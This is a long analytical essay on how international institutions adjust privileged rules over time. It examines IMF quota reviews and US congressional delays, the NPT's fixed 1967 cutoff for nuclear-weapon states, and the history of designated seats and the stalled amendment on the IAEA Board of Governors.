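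The quota increases needed the consent of members with 70 percent of quotas, a threshold other countries could meet without the United States. But the governors had made the increases conditional on an amendment under which members would elect all the directors on the Executive Board, which runs the Fund's daily business. At the time, the five members with the largest quotas each appointed a director. By early 2015, 147 members had accepted the amendment, but they held only about 77 percent of the votes, short of the required 85 percent.

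American law bars the government from accepting an amendment or a larger quota unless Congress agrees. The Obama administration had promoted the reform and asked Congress several times to approve it. Congress did so in December 2015, more than three years after the governors' target date. In return, Congress wanted the IMF to abolish an exception, created for Greece in 2010, that allowed very large loans to countries with doubtful debts if a default might spread. According to the IMF, the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, and members could then pay for their larger quotas.

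Congress delayed the reform because it had other priorities and doubts about the IMF. The US administration had negotiated the reform and wanted it to pass. The reform barely affected the American share of votes and never threatened the American veto, so the delay was not a case of a dominant state protecting its votes. A threshold that makes one country's agreement indispensable also lets opponents within that country block a reform, including those who care little about how other members divide their votes.

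### The 15th and 16th reviews

The long wait delayed the next review, because members did not want to renegotiate quotas before the last increase had taken effect. The 15th review ended in February 2020 without an increase. The Trump administration considered the Fund's resources sufficient, and members expanded the Fund's borrowing instead.

On 15 December 2023 the governors concluded the 16th review with a 50 percent quota increase for every member. Yaregal reports that this would raise total quotas from about SDR 476 billion to 715 billion. The increase would also replace some of the money the Fund borrows. China's quota would grow from about SDR 30.5 billion to 45.7 billion, and its share of the total would stay at 6.40 percent. Some members had wanted quota shares realigned, but this was left to the next review (Context.ph's *IMF executive board green lights proposal boosting member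 country quota contributions*).

The increase has not taken effect. It requires the consent of members with 85 percent of quotas and the agreement of participants in one of the Fund's borrowing arrangements. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 percent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF. They included China, India, Japan, Germany and Russia, but not the United States. If the 58 other members that had yet to consent all did so, the total would reach only 82.6 percent. American consent alone would have raised the October total to about 90 percent.

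The US Treasury supports the increase. Its fiscal 2026 request to Congress failed largely because of a dispute over accounting (Debevoise and Bombassaro, 2026, *The President's FY27 Budget Request and the International Financial Institutions*). The Treasury regards a larger quota combined with a smaller credit line to the Fund as an exchange of assets that costs nothing, but the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the White House budget office calculated the cost differently. The administration repeated the request in April 2026, after the CBO had lowered its estimate.

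In June 2026 French Hill, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, proposed attaching the authorization to another bill. His *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Hill 2026) would have allowed the United States to consent to a quota increase of SDR 41.5 billion, half its present quota, once Congress had also appropriated the money. It would also have instructed American representatives to oppose a larger role for China's currency in valuing the special drawing right unless China met conditions on its exchange rate and its treatment of debtor countries. As in 2015, the need for congressional approval gave legislators a chance to pursue other aims at the Fund.

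The United States had still not given its consent in April 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair’s summary analysis Spring Meetings 2026* (2026). It had not done so by 14 October, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was working to secure congressional approval (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026)). By then the Executive Board had extended the deadline for consent several times, most recently to 15 November 2026.

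This delay is harder to explain as a defence of privilege than the one before 2016. The increase has been pending for almost three years, even though it would leave the American voting share unchanged and make the Fund less dependent on borrowing.

### The Diriyah principles

Members had meanwhile made little progress on the realignment they had postponed. In autumn 2024 the International Monetary and Financial Committee, the ministers who guide the Fund's work, promised to develop "possible approaches" to it by June 2025. In April 2025 the committee moved the date to spring 2026, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025). By October 2025 the committee's chair was describing a more modest task, "developing principles to guide future discussions" on quotas and governance, in a statement published by the IMF (2025).

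The result was the Diriyah Guiding Principles, eight paragraphs that the IMF (2026) published in April. Under them, changes in quota shares should "better reflect members’ relative positions in the world economy", reduce gaps in representation and protect the shares of the poorest members. Members should also carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner", which applies most obviously to the United States. The committee chair's statement, which the IMF (2026) published on 17 April, endorsed the principles and called for approvals under the 16th review "with no further delay".

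The principles contain no formula, target share or deadline. Their preamble records that members agreed to work on a new formula but disagreed about whether the present one still meets the standards they set for it in 2008. Members may take account of any "other considerations" they think relevant, so they need not follow the formula's results.

The principle that no single review should bring "excessive change" in any member's share, up or down, could also slow realignment. The 2010 reform raised China's share by 2.4 percentage points. At that rate, China would need about three more reviews to reach its present calculated share, or fifteen years if every review finished on time and no legislature caused a delay.

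The 17th review is due by December 2028, and the largest members want different things from it. TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议* reports that Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank, called for early agreement on a new formula and a clear timetable for a "meaningful" shift in shares at a meeting of the ministers' committee in Bangkok in October 2026. Bessent also wants a new formula, and says any realignment should reflect members' positions in the world economy. But he thinks future reviews should start from how much money the Fund needs, and he thinks it has enough now. If members accept this, they may decide not to add more, and without an increase they have no practical way to move shares.

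### Shares have moved, with a lag

The reviews' record of keeping votes in line with economic weight looks better over eighty years than over the last sixteen. The table compares the quotas agreed at Bretton Woods with those in force in late 2025, before any increase from the 16th review.

| Member | Share of quotas, 1944 | Share of quotas, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.3% | 17.4% |
| United Kingdom | 14.8% | 4.2% |
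| Soviet Union, later Russia | 13.6% | 2.7% |
| China | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| France | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| India | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| Canada | 3.4% | 2.3% |
| Brazil | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Japan | Not a member | 6.5% |
| Germany | Not a member | 5.6% |

Britain's share has fallen by more than two-thirds, and two countries defeated in the war now rank second and fourth. Nothing comparable has happened to the permanent seats on the Security Council. Some of the change in shares has little to do with the reviews, though. Membership has grown from about 45 to 191, and each new quota reduces the shares of existing members. Britain's original share covered its colonies, and India's covered what is now Pakistan and Bangladesh.

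China's two figures are almost equal, but its share fell and then recovered between them. The government on Taiwan held the seat until 1980 with its 1944 quota, whose share of the total had fallen below 2 percent as other quotas grew. Beijing obtained a larger quota soon after taking over the seat, and its share rose further in later decades.

Kaya (2015), in *Power And Global Economic Institutions*, argues that existing theories don't explain why rising states gain votes so late. Scholars who emphasize power expect a dominant state to let rising states have more votes, because otherwise the organization will become irrelevant. Scholars who emphasize institutions expect the same concession, to keep other states willing to take part. Kaya's explanation is that each organization adjusts how much influence economic power has.

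Kaya's main evidence is a comparison with the World Bank. Both organizations changed their voting shares between 2008 and 2010, but Brazil, China and India converted more of their economic growth into votes at the IMF than at the Bank. The United States could block an amendment in either organization, so its veto alone cannot explain the difference. Kaya points to what the leading members see as each organization's purpose and to how each organization raises money. The World Bank's main lending arm borrows on capital markets, whereas the IMF's permanent resources come from its members' quotas, so the IMF has more reason to seek larger contributions from growing economies.

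That supports the continuing-power explanation, with the qualification that a rising state gains votes mainly when the organization needs its money.

IMF quotas can lag behind economic weight by more than two decades. Japan's economy overtook Britain's in the late 1960s, but its quota did not do so until 1992, when the increases from the ninth review took effect. China's economy overtook Japan's in 2010, the year of the last realignment, but its quota has remained slightly smaller than Japan's ever since. If China waited as long as Japan did, its quota would catch up in the mid-2030s, so its present share could still reflect a lag rather than permanent exclusion. The 17th and 18th reviews are due before then, in 2028 and 2033.

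## The 1967 date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty: is a rule that cannot adapt a defect or the purpose?

IMF voting shares adjust slowly to changes in economic weight, and many governments regard the delay as a fault. The NPT's negotiators deliberately chose a definition of a nuclear-weapon state that would not adapt. It covers only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, whatever happens later to any state's arsenal or economy. In return, the negotiators made promises to the other states, and much of the later conflict over the treaty has been about those promises.

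### A deadline that had already passed

The division of states into two groups is older than the treaty. In 1961 the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution calling for an agreement under which states with nuclear weapons would not hand over control of them and other states would not acquire them. Governments negotiated the treaty mainly in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, co-chaired by William Foster of the United States and Alexei Roshchin of the Soviet Union. France had a seat but did not attend, and China was not a member.

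The date first appeared in the draft that the co-chairmen presented on 24 August 1967, and nobody altered the wording of the definition of a nuclear-weapon state afterwards. Roland Timerbaev, a member of the Soviet delegation, drew on archives and his own memory for his history of the talks, *Russia And Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999). He writes that the definition answered a worry that a state might build nuclear weapons after the treaty took effect and then move into the nuclear category.

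The U.S. State Department's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) gave other governments the same reason. It justified the choice of 1 January by citing a General Assembly resolution of late 1966, which had urged states to do nothing that would spread nuclear weapons while the treaty was under negotiation. Both explanations come from states that the rule favoured. But the use of a past date is consistent with them, because a future deadline would have invited governments to test before it. By August 1967, a state could no longer qualify by conducting its first test. The last state to qualify, China, had first tested in October 1964.

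In June 1967 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, acknowledged to the US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, that the treaty was discriminatory. He called this inherent in the treaty and thought governments should simply admit it, according to an internal history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which Foster headed.

### An amendment rule meant to be hard to use

A fixed date offers little protection if the parties can easily move it. Timerbaev writes that the superpowers deliberately made the treaty hard to amend because they considered the amendment procedure essential to its strength.

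The nuclear-weapon states' veto over amendments came from the Soviet draft of 1965. The American draft had no amendment clause. Foster reluctantly accepted the veto in 1966, and in exchange the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a review conference, according to another volume of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history.

States without nuclear weapons disliked the veto and objected that an amendment could bind a party that had never approved it. In June 1967 Foster offered Roshchin two remedies. Amendments could bind only the parties that ratified them, or they could bind everyone but require the approval of all nuclear-weapon states and all parties on the IAEA's Board of Governors. The Soviet Union chose the second, which Britain had suggested. Romania and Brazil then asked for the first. Roshchin resisted because it would leave parties with different obligations,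 but Foster warned that a country bound against its will might withdraw. In December he proposed a text that combined the two remedies, which became the final rule.

The rule therefore became harder to use partly because non-nuclear states wanted protection. West Germany was dissatisfied with a veto for nuclear-weapon states alone, and American officials reassured it that some members of Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would always sit on the Board. This resembles the insurance that Daßler and colleagues expect weaker states to demand. The same protection means that anyone who wants to move the 1967 date needs the consent of many governments that would gain nothing from the change.

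### What the other states won

The draft of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in its preamble. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, had asked for a binding article in March 1966. Mexico proposed one in September 1967 that would have obliged nuclear-weapon states to negotiate an end to testing and production and the elimination of their stockpiles and delivery systems. In January 1968 the superpowers accepted a duty to negotiate in good faith but dropped Mexico's list, arguing that specific measures could endanger the whole agreement. Sweden then persuaded them to add that the arms race should end "at an early date". Romania wanted concrete measures within five years, but the Soviet Union refused.

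The resulting Article VI sets no deadline, but the inspection article required non-nuclear parties to begin negotiating inspection agreements with the IAEA within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force (text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Rauf (2021), in *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference*, gives this imbalance as the main reason for review conferences. Most parties had to accept inspection straight away, while a few promised to disarm eventually, so the majority wanted regular opportunities to check on those few.

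The Soviet Union had agreed to only one review conference, five years after entry into force. When Japan proposed one every five years, Soviet negotiators objected that this would contradict the idea of a permanent treaty. Sweden's compromise let a majority of the parties request further conferences at five-year intervals. Britain secured a provision that the conferences would examine progress towards the aims in the preamble, which described disarmament in more detail than Article VI.

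### The argument over duration

Both superpowers wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. The State Department argued that permanence would inspire confidence, and that amendments and the review conference would allow any needed adjustment. The second argument was not very convincing, because under the same draft any nuclear-weapon state could block an amendment and the review conference could not change the text.

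Italy led the opposition in Geneva, arguing that a permanent commitment by non-nuclear countries would imply a political disparity between them and the nuclear powers. It also saw a time limit as leverage. In 1965 its foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, had proposed that states renounce nuclear weapons for a set period, during which they could press the nuclear powers to disarm. West Germany had no seat on the committee but also wanted a short term. Its foreign minister, Willy Brandt, wrote to Rusk in October 1967 proposing renewal every five years. Timerbaev reports that many delegates believed the Italians and Germans were working together.

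Switzerland, also outside the committee, told Roshchin in a memorandum of November 1967 that an indefinite treaty was hard to accept in a field where science developed so quickly and unpredictably, with large military, political and economic consequences. It preferred a fixed term, followed by a conference to review the treaty and decide whether to renew it. Unlike Italy's argument about leverage, this objection would still apply if the nuclear powers kept every promise.

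The Swiss objection had some merit. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that a country could lawfully develop most of what it needed for a bomb, withdraw from the treaty and then build one quickly. The warning is in declassified documents described in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). But governments have tightened inspection without amending the treaty. In the late 1990s they introduced an Additional Protocol, which allows the IAEA to inspect suspect sites at short notice in countries that accept it.

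Several American officials were willing to compromise on duration. In August 1966, Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, had suggested a renewable term of five or ten years, partly to reassure states that feared renouncing nuclear weapons forever. The main proposals differed in length and in who could end a party's obligations.

| Proposal | Term | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Italy and Japan, early 1967 | No fixed term | Any party may leave if there is no progress on disarmament within five years |
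| US-Soviet draft, August 1967 | Unlimited | Any party may leave if extraordinary events jeopardize its supreme interests |
| Italy, October 1967 | An unspecified number of years, renewed automatically | Any party may decline renewal by giving six months' notice |
| Switzerland, November 1967 | Fixed | A conference decides whether to renew |
| United States, December 1967 | Open-ended, with a conference after 25 years | Any party may leave after the conference |
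| Final text, January 1968 | Conference after 25 years | A majority may choose a fixed extension; the clause on extraordinary events also applies |

Soviet delegates had told the Americans privately that any period under 25 years was not worth considering, but Australia's prime minister thought 25 years was too long to give up the nuclear option. The final text kept the 25 years but replaced each party's right to leave with a collective decision at a conference, which could choose how long to extend the treaty but could not let it lapse.

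### Why the parties made it permanent

The 1995 conference was the treaty's one scheduled chance to set a further limited term, and the nuclear-weapon states had no veto. A fixed extension would not have changed the 1967 date, but it could have let the other parties decide again later whether enough disarmament had taken place. Instead, the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote, after establishing that a majority supported this.

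Rauf, who was in Canada's delegation, describes the bargain as "permanence with accountability". Review conferences would now take place every five years without a special request. The preparatory meetings, which had dealt only with procedure, would also discuss how well the parties were carrying out the treaty. The parties adopted a set of principles and objectives on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East. According to Timerbaev, the nuclear powers also reaffirmed their commitment to seek to eliminate their arsenals.

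The extension was final, but the promises made in return depended on governments continuing to honour them. In 1996 states completed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, but three decades later NPT members were still calling on nuclear-weapon states to ratify it. Rauf reports that at the preparatory meetings of 2017–2019 the United States weakened or rejected disarmament commitments from 1995, 2000 and 2010.

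The 1995 decision supports Ikenberry's view that states without special rights may defend an order that favours others. These states could have chosen a limited term for the treaty but made it permanent. Many had good reason to, since an approaching end date might have encouraged their neighbours to prepare for a world without the treaty. But they were deciding how long to keep the treaty, not whether it should have two classes of state. Changing the classes would have required an amendment, which any nuclear-weapon state could block.

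### Which states the date admitted and excluded

France and China received nuclear-weapon status under the treaty without helping to negotiate it. China denounced the 1967 draft as a hoax. In *The question of the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs recorded the objection that the treaty would "legalize discrimination between States". France abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968, by 95 votes to 4 with 21 abstentions, but promised to behave as if it had signed. When both countries joined in the 1990s, more than twenty years later, they still entered as nuclear-weapon states and gained a veto over amendments.

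India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, after the treaty's deadline, and tested again in 1998. Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* explains that India considers the treaty discriminatory but has sought recognition as a nuclear-weapon state. The date was only one of the reasons India stayed out. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to be free to build nuclear weapons because of China and Pakistan. India's ambassador in Geneva also wanted every party to stop making the weapons and accept international controls, which a later cutoff would not have achieved. The suppliers' exemption of 2008 has since made exclusion less of a disadvantage.

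Pakistan would not join the treaty without India, and it first tested a nuclear weapon in 1998. A cutoff just late enough to include India's first test would still exclude Pakistan, and would probably make the treaty even less acceptable to it. A cutoff at the end of 1998 would admit both countries.

Israel would remain outside in either case. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* dates Israel's secret acquisition of the ability to build a nuclear device to around 1967, but Israel has never acknowledged a test. A later cutoff would therefore help Israel only if it revealed an earlier test or conducted one before the new date.

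South Africa built several nuclear devices in the 1970s and 1980s without testing them, then gave them up and joined the treaty in 1991 as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under the 1967 cutoff, it could not have joined and kept them. The rule was meant to produce this result, but South Africa was also ending apartheid and its regional wars, so the date may have mattered little.

The closed class has therefore limited which states are legally recognized as nuclear-weapon states more successfully than it has limited which states have the weapons. Five nuclear-armed states belong to the treaty, and NTI's *The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2024) lists India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea as nuclear-armed states outside it.

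### Three failed review conferences

Review conferences try to agree on a final document by consensus. Rauf explains that in practice consensus means no party openly objects, so one government can prevent agreement. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 produced no final document, and in 1995 the parties agreed on the extension but not on a review of the treaty's operation. Timerbaev attributes these failures to disputes over disarmament, especially nuclear testing. The 2005 conference also failed, as have the last three.

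*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The dispute went back to the 1995 Middle East resolution, which was part of the deal that made the treaty permanent. In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

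The 2026 conference broke down mainly over Iran. The final draft stated that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not submit the document for adoption.

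The United States then proposed that the parties adopt the section on improving the review process separately. Russia and China objected, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The draft would have scheduled structured discussions of the nuclear-weapon states' own reports at the next conference, in 2031. Many governments had wanted such discussions to make these states more accountable.

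The immediate disputes at these three conferences did not concern the 1967 date. The date alone also cannot explain why some conferences fail, because it applied when others succeeded. In 1985 the parties agreed on a final document even though nuclear arsenals were close to their Cold War peak and Israel had destroyed an inspected reactor in Iraq. Rauf thinks conferences usually fail because of deeper political conflicts outside the treaty.

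Inequality between the two classes still caused tension in 2026. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations lists other wording that negotiators removed or weakened, including the principle that indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), attributes the failure mainly to the Iran conflict but thinks another dispute might have caused it anyway. It expects many non-nuclear states to conclude that the five care only about keeping nuclear weapons from others.

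### Should the date be able to move?

Suppose the parties had agreed to update the cutoff every 25 years. A government considering a nuclear test would know that it only had to withstand sanctions and isolation until the next update. After that it could lawfully keep its weapons, veto amendments and avoid the inspections that non-nuclear parties must accept. States that had given up nuclear programmes would see others rewarded for continuing theirs, and might reconsider. So might the neighbours of the rewarded states. In the 1960s, Pakistan refused to join the treaty after India did, and Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil did.

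The treaty's record gives this argument some support. In the mid-1960s US intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to acquire nuclear weapons. Only five more countries developed them after the treaty opened for signature, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. The National Security Archive reports that most specialists credit the treaty with some effect but disagree about how much. The Norwegian analysts Morten Maerli and Sverre Lodgaard think there would be many more nuclear-armed states without it, whereas the political scientist Etel Solingen thinks domestic politics may have mattered more. Neither judgement separates the effect of the cutoff date from the effects of inspections, alliances and American pressure.

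The opposing argument is that a permanent two-class system weakens the consent on which the treaty depends. Italian officials complained of "second-class status" in 1968. In 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the five nuclear-weapon states that it was wrong to assume others would keep their obligations if the five did not disarm. New START, the last treaty limiting the US and Russian arsenals, the world's two largest, had expired that February. But only North Korea has left the NPT so far, and most governments unhappy with the pace of disarmament have stayed while supporting further measures, such as the 2017 ban treaty. The damage is easier to see in negotiations, where Timerbaev says the dispute made additional non-proliferation measures harder to agree on.

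These arguments are compatible because they concern different changes. The argument for a fixed date is that the treaty should not admit more nuclear-weapon states, while most non-nuclear parties complain that the existing ones have kept their weapons. Moving the date would not help Mexico or Sweden, which would then face more states with lawful arsenals. The rule was meant to keep newcomers out, so its rigidity on that point is hard to call a defect.

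The stronger criticism is that under this rule a state cannot leave the privileged class, even by disarming. Since the definition depends only on a past explosion, the United Kingdom could dismantle its last warhead and still be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. It would keep its veto over amendments and remain exempt from the article that forbids other parties to acquire nuclear weapons.

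## The IAEA Board: do seats awarded by a criterion adapt better than seats awarded by name?

The IAEA's Statute, written a decade before the NPT, also favours states with nuclear expertise, but it sets no cutoff date. It reserves seats on the Board of Governors for whichever members are "most advanced" at the time, so the Board can replace a member that falls behind without amending the treaty. Yet all ten countries that held these seats in 1957 held them again in 2025–26.

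The seats are worth having because the Board has unusual power. Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* explains that the Board approves inspection agreements, judges whether a state has broken one and reports violations to the Security Council. The Board also draws up the budget, which the General Conference of all members can send back but not change.

### A formula in place of names

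An early draft of the Statute, by the United States and seven other governments, named eight uranium producers that would share five seats. It named them because some production figures were still secret and the list had to be politically balanced. Five more seats would go to the main contributors of technical help and nuclear material, and the General Conference would elect six members. According to Mayhew, Israel commented that no major international organization chose its governing body by "so tortuous a method".

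Twelve governments met in Washington from February to April 1956 to revise the draft. Developing countries feared that suppliers of nuclear material and technology would run the agency. India's delegate warned that a Board dominated by a few industrial countries would produce "in the atomic age a colonial situation" as bad as any before it.

India also proposed the formula that the group adopted, with small changes. It used eight regions. Europe had two (Western and Eastern), as did the Americas (North America and Latin America). Three covered the rest of Asia and the Pacific: the Far East, South Asia, and South East Asia and the Pacific. The eighth combined Africa with the Middle East. Each year the outgoing Board would designate the five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy including the production of source materials", which meant chiefly uranium. It would then designate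 the most advanced member in each region that the five did not cover. The first five were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. That left five regions, whose seats went to Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan.

Three more seats went to suppliers. The Statute did name the four countries that took turns in two of them: Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal. The third was for a provider of technical assistance. The General Conference elected the other ten members for two-year terms, one from each region except North America and three from anywhere. The last three became known as floating seats.

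All twelve negotiating governments benefited from this. Fischer, who took part in the talks, points out that nine of them could expect continuous seats and the other three a seat every second year. When 80-odd states met in New York that autumn to approve the Statute, the twelve defended what they called a "delicate balance". Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria asked for a guarantee of two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. Mexico replied that Latin America would then want a guarantee too. The proposal failed, and a South African delegate later reported that the vote was tied.

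### Three amendments that took effect

Some governments believed the Washington negotiators had privately agreed to give Africa and the Middle East one of the floating seats. But in 1957 the General Conference elected only Egypt from that region and rejected Morocco. African states felt cheated, and in 1960 the Conference asked the Board to draft an amendment. The Soviet Union wanted to go further and divide the Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries, but it made no formal proposal. In 1961 the Conference approved two more elected seats and guaranteed three to Latin America and three to Africa and the Middle East.

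At the same session, the General Conference again elected no African country to the Board. The Board then invited Ghana and Tunisia to attend its meetings without a vote, which some members called "second-class membership". The amendment took effect in February 1963, and that autumn Congo and Morocco won seats.

The second expansion followed the NPT, which greatly increased the agency's inspection work. By February 1970 a committee had eight competing proposals. The Board met five times without reaching a consensus, then sent five texts to the General Conference with no recommendation. The Conference voted 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, for a plan backed by Western and many developing countries. The Soviet Union had supported a smaller Board and warned that upsetting the political balance of 1956 might discourage states from joining the NPT.

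This amendment raised the number of seats for the most advanced members from five to nine and the number of elected seats from 12 to 22. It made Africa a region of its own, joined the Middle East to South Asia and abolished the supplier seats. West Germany and Italy gained designated seats. Under the old rule, each would have had to displace one of the top five members, since France and Britain already represented Western Europe.

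The third amendment made room for the People's Republic of China, which joined the agency in 1984, by replacing "nine" with "ten" in two places. The sponsors listed in the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI.A.1 of the Statute* (1984) included the United States, the Soviet Union, India and Pakistan. Mayhew found that the Board recommended the change without discussion. Even so, the amendment took more than five years to enter into force, which it did on 28 December 1989, according to an IAEA notice.

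China did not have to wait for ratification. It has held a designated seat since 1984, because the old wording allowed this. The Board could, for example, count China among the nine most advanced members in place of India, which would then qualify as the most advanced member in its own region. That gave thirteen designated members instead of twelve. Ratification was probably slow because it was not urgent, since nobody had opposed the amendment and China already had its seat.

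| Amendment | Board size | First proposal | Approved | In force | Time from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More elected seats | 23 to 25 | February 1961 | Autumn 1961 | 20 February 1963 | 2 years |
| More designated and elected seats | 25 to 34 | Early 1969 | Autumn 1970 | 1 June 1973 | About 4 years |
| A seat for China | 34 to 35 | June 1984 | 27 September 1984 | 28 December 1989 | 5½ years |
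| More seats and a list of regions | 35 to 43 | June 1998 | 1 October 1999 | Not in force | More than 28 years so far |

### Twenty-two years of negotiation

The fourth amendment grew out of a complaint about elected seats. In 1977 Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan proposed five more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Pakistan calculated that countries in those two regions waited more than nine years on average between turns on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere. Britain doubted that a larger Board would be efficient. The United States argued that technology and financial support should count as well as geography. Bangladesh replied that the United States had invented a new definition of fair geographical distribution.

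The General Conference asked for further consultations year after year, while other governments tried to define who deserved a designated seat. In 1982 Spain proposed giving these seats to the countries with the most nuclear generating capacity and increasing the number of seats as the agency's membership grew. The Board would then have changed automatically as capacity and membership changed. But developing countries mostly kept to their own proposal, and when Spain revised its plan in 1985, Chile objected that Latin America would lose relative weight.

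A working group in 1988 compared six ways to distribute seats, including by population, nuclear power, research capability and financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s an expert group nearly agreed on a set of indicators but could not agree how to weight them. The IAEA therefore still has no agreed measure of "most advanced", whereas governments at the IMF have a formula and argue over whether to apply it.

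In 1997 the Board's Canadian chairman combined three disputed issues into a package: a larger Board, non-binding indicators for designation, and a list assigning every member to a region. The list was the most sensitive part because Israel belonged to no regional group, and Arab governments would not accept it in the Middle East and South Asia group before a peace settlement. The IAEA's *Article VI of the Statute* (1999) records that India, speaking for that group, asked for an assurance that Israel's assignment would depend on the success of the peace process.

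Slovenia, which then chaired the Board, offered a safeguard that satisfied most Arab governments. The Board and the General Conference would each have to approve the list by 90 percent of those voting, rather than two-thirds, and any later change would also need consensus within every region it affected.

The remaining argument was over fractions of a seat. Several regions could claim the same floating seat in turn, so negotiators counted each region's share as a fraction. On 24 September 1999, a week before the vote, the Board was stuck on how six regions should share one seat. South Africa's governor said it would be a pity to fail over a sixth of a seat, and Australia's observed that no region was offering to give up its sixth, according to the IAEA. Argentina blamed the Statute's regions, which it said belonged to a world that no longer existed.

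### Why the 1999 amendment is not in force

The amendment would raise designated seats from 13 to 18 and elected seats from 22 to 25. It would also assign each region a fixed number of designated seats. A Moroccan draft with the same totals gave Western Europe four designated seats, the Far East three, and Africa two.

Acceptance by two-thirds of the members is only the first condition, and the 70 acceptances so far are well short of the 121 required. The gap does not appear to be closing. By Mayhew's figures, the number needed rose by about four every three years between 2007 and 2025, while acceptances rose by one a year between 2017 and 2025.

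Growth in membership is only part of the explanation. Even if membership had stayed at the 128 counted in the Board's 1999 tables, the amendment would not have reached the required two-thirds, or 86 members, in 27 years.

The second condition is the list of regions, which members have not agreed on. Four members could reject it if all 35 Board members voted, as could nineteen if all 181 members voted in the General Conference. When Mayhew asked governments whether there was a draft, some said the subject was too sensitive for one to exist, and others said there were several. The lack of an agreed list may also discourage governments from accepting the amendment, because a government that takes it through its parliament cannot expect any new seats until the members settle the list.

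There is less evidence that the countries with designated seats are holding the amendment back. Developed countries did resist a larger Board for decades, and in 1999 the European Union still saw no compelling reason for one. But the IAEA's *Record of the Tenth Meeting* (2024) shows that at the 2024 General Conference China called for the amendment's quick entry into force, and Britain, Brazil and the European Union were among the hosts of an event to promote it. Public support is weak evidence because it is easy to give, as the Security Council negotiations showed. Stronger evidence is that most of the members without a regional group have not accepted the amendment either, even though the list would give them a region. Iran considers the Board "self-perpetuating" and wants a complete redesign instead.

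### Members without a region

The Statute names the eight regions but does not say which countries belong to each. The regional groups decide this by consensus and have no duty to admit anyone. They also agree whose turn it is to stand for an elected seat, so a member outside every group has no way to get a seat on the Board.

Kazakhstan spent more than thirty years in this position, although it became the world's largest uranium producer. In 2023 it circulated a list of 17 such members, known as "arealess" states, and the General Conference voted 99 to 2, with 16 abstentions, to encourage the groups to be flexible. In 2024, the Middle East and South Asia group admitted Bahrain and Nepal, and South East Asia and the Pacific admitted Brunei.

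The Eastern European group could not agree to admit Kazakhstan, Tajikistan or Uzbekistan. Kazakhstan argued that it did not need a group's permission, because the Statute refers to geographical areas rather than groups and every country is in one. It threatened to withhold voluntary contributions, proposed going to the International Court of Justice and reserved the right to stand for the Board on its own.

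Shortly before the 2025 General Conference, it announced that it would run for a Far East seat against the Philippines. To avoid a contested election, governments agreed on the conference floor that the Far East group would admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless someone objected by November. The Philippines won the seat, and the group later admitted Kazakhstan.

Twelve members still had no region in September 2026: Israel, Cambodia, Laos, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and six Pacific island countries. An informal proposal would have required any group that left an application unanswered to give the applicant one of its elected seats, one time only. The proposal gained little support.

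Kazakhstan was admitted without any change to the Statute, so the exclusion comes largely from practice. The regional groups have kept some IAEA members out, even though the Statute might allow any member to stand. At the UN and the IMF, by contrast, informal changes in practice helped members get around a rigid text.

### The criterion or the regions?

The criterion did allow some changes without an amendment. Brazil held Latin America's designated seat in 1957, Argentina in 1963, and Brazil again in 1973. South Africa lost its seat in 1977, during apartheid, and regained it in 1995. Its level of technology cannot explain the loss, because it was developing nuclear weapons at the time. The other members evidently treated "most advanced" as open to political interpretation.

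These changes were exceptions. The IAEA lists 35 Board members for 2025–26. The General Conference elected 22 of them, 11 in 2024 (IAEA 2024) and 11 in 2025. The other 13 are the ten countries designated in 1957, with Russia in place of the Soviet Union, plus China, Germany and the Netherlands. Most of these 13 are still important nuclear countries, so their seats could reflect either continuing power or inherited privilege.

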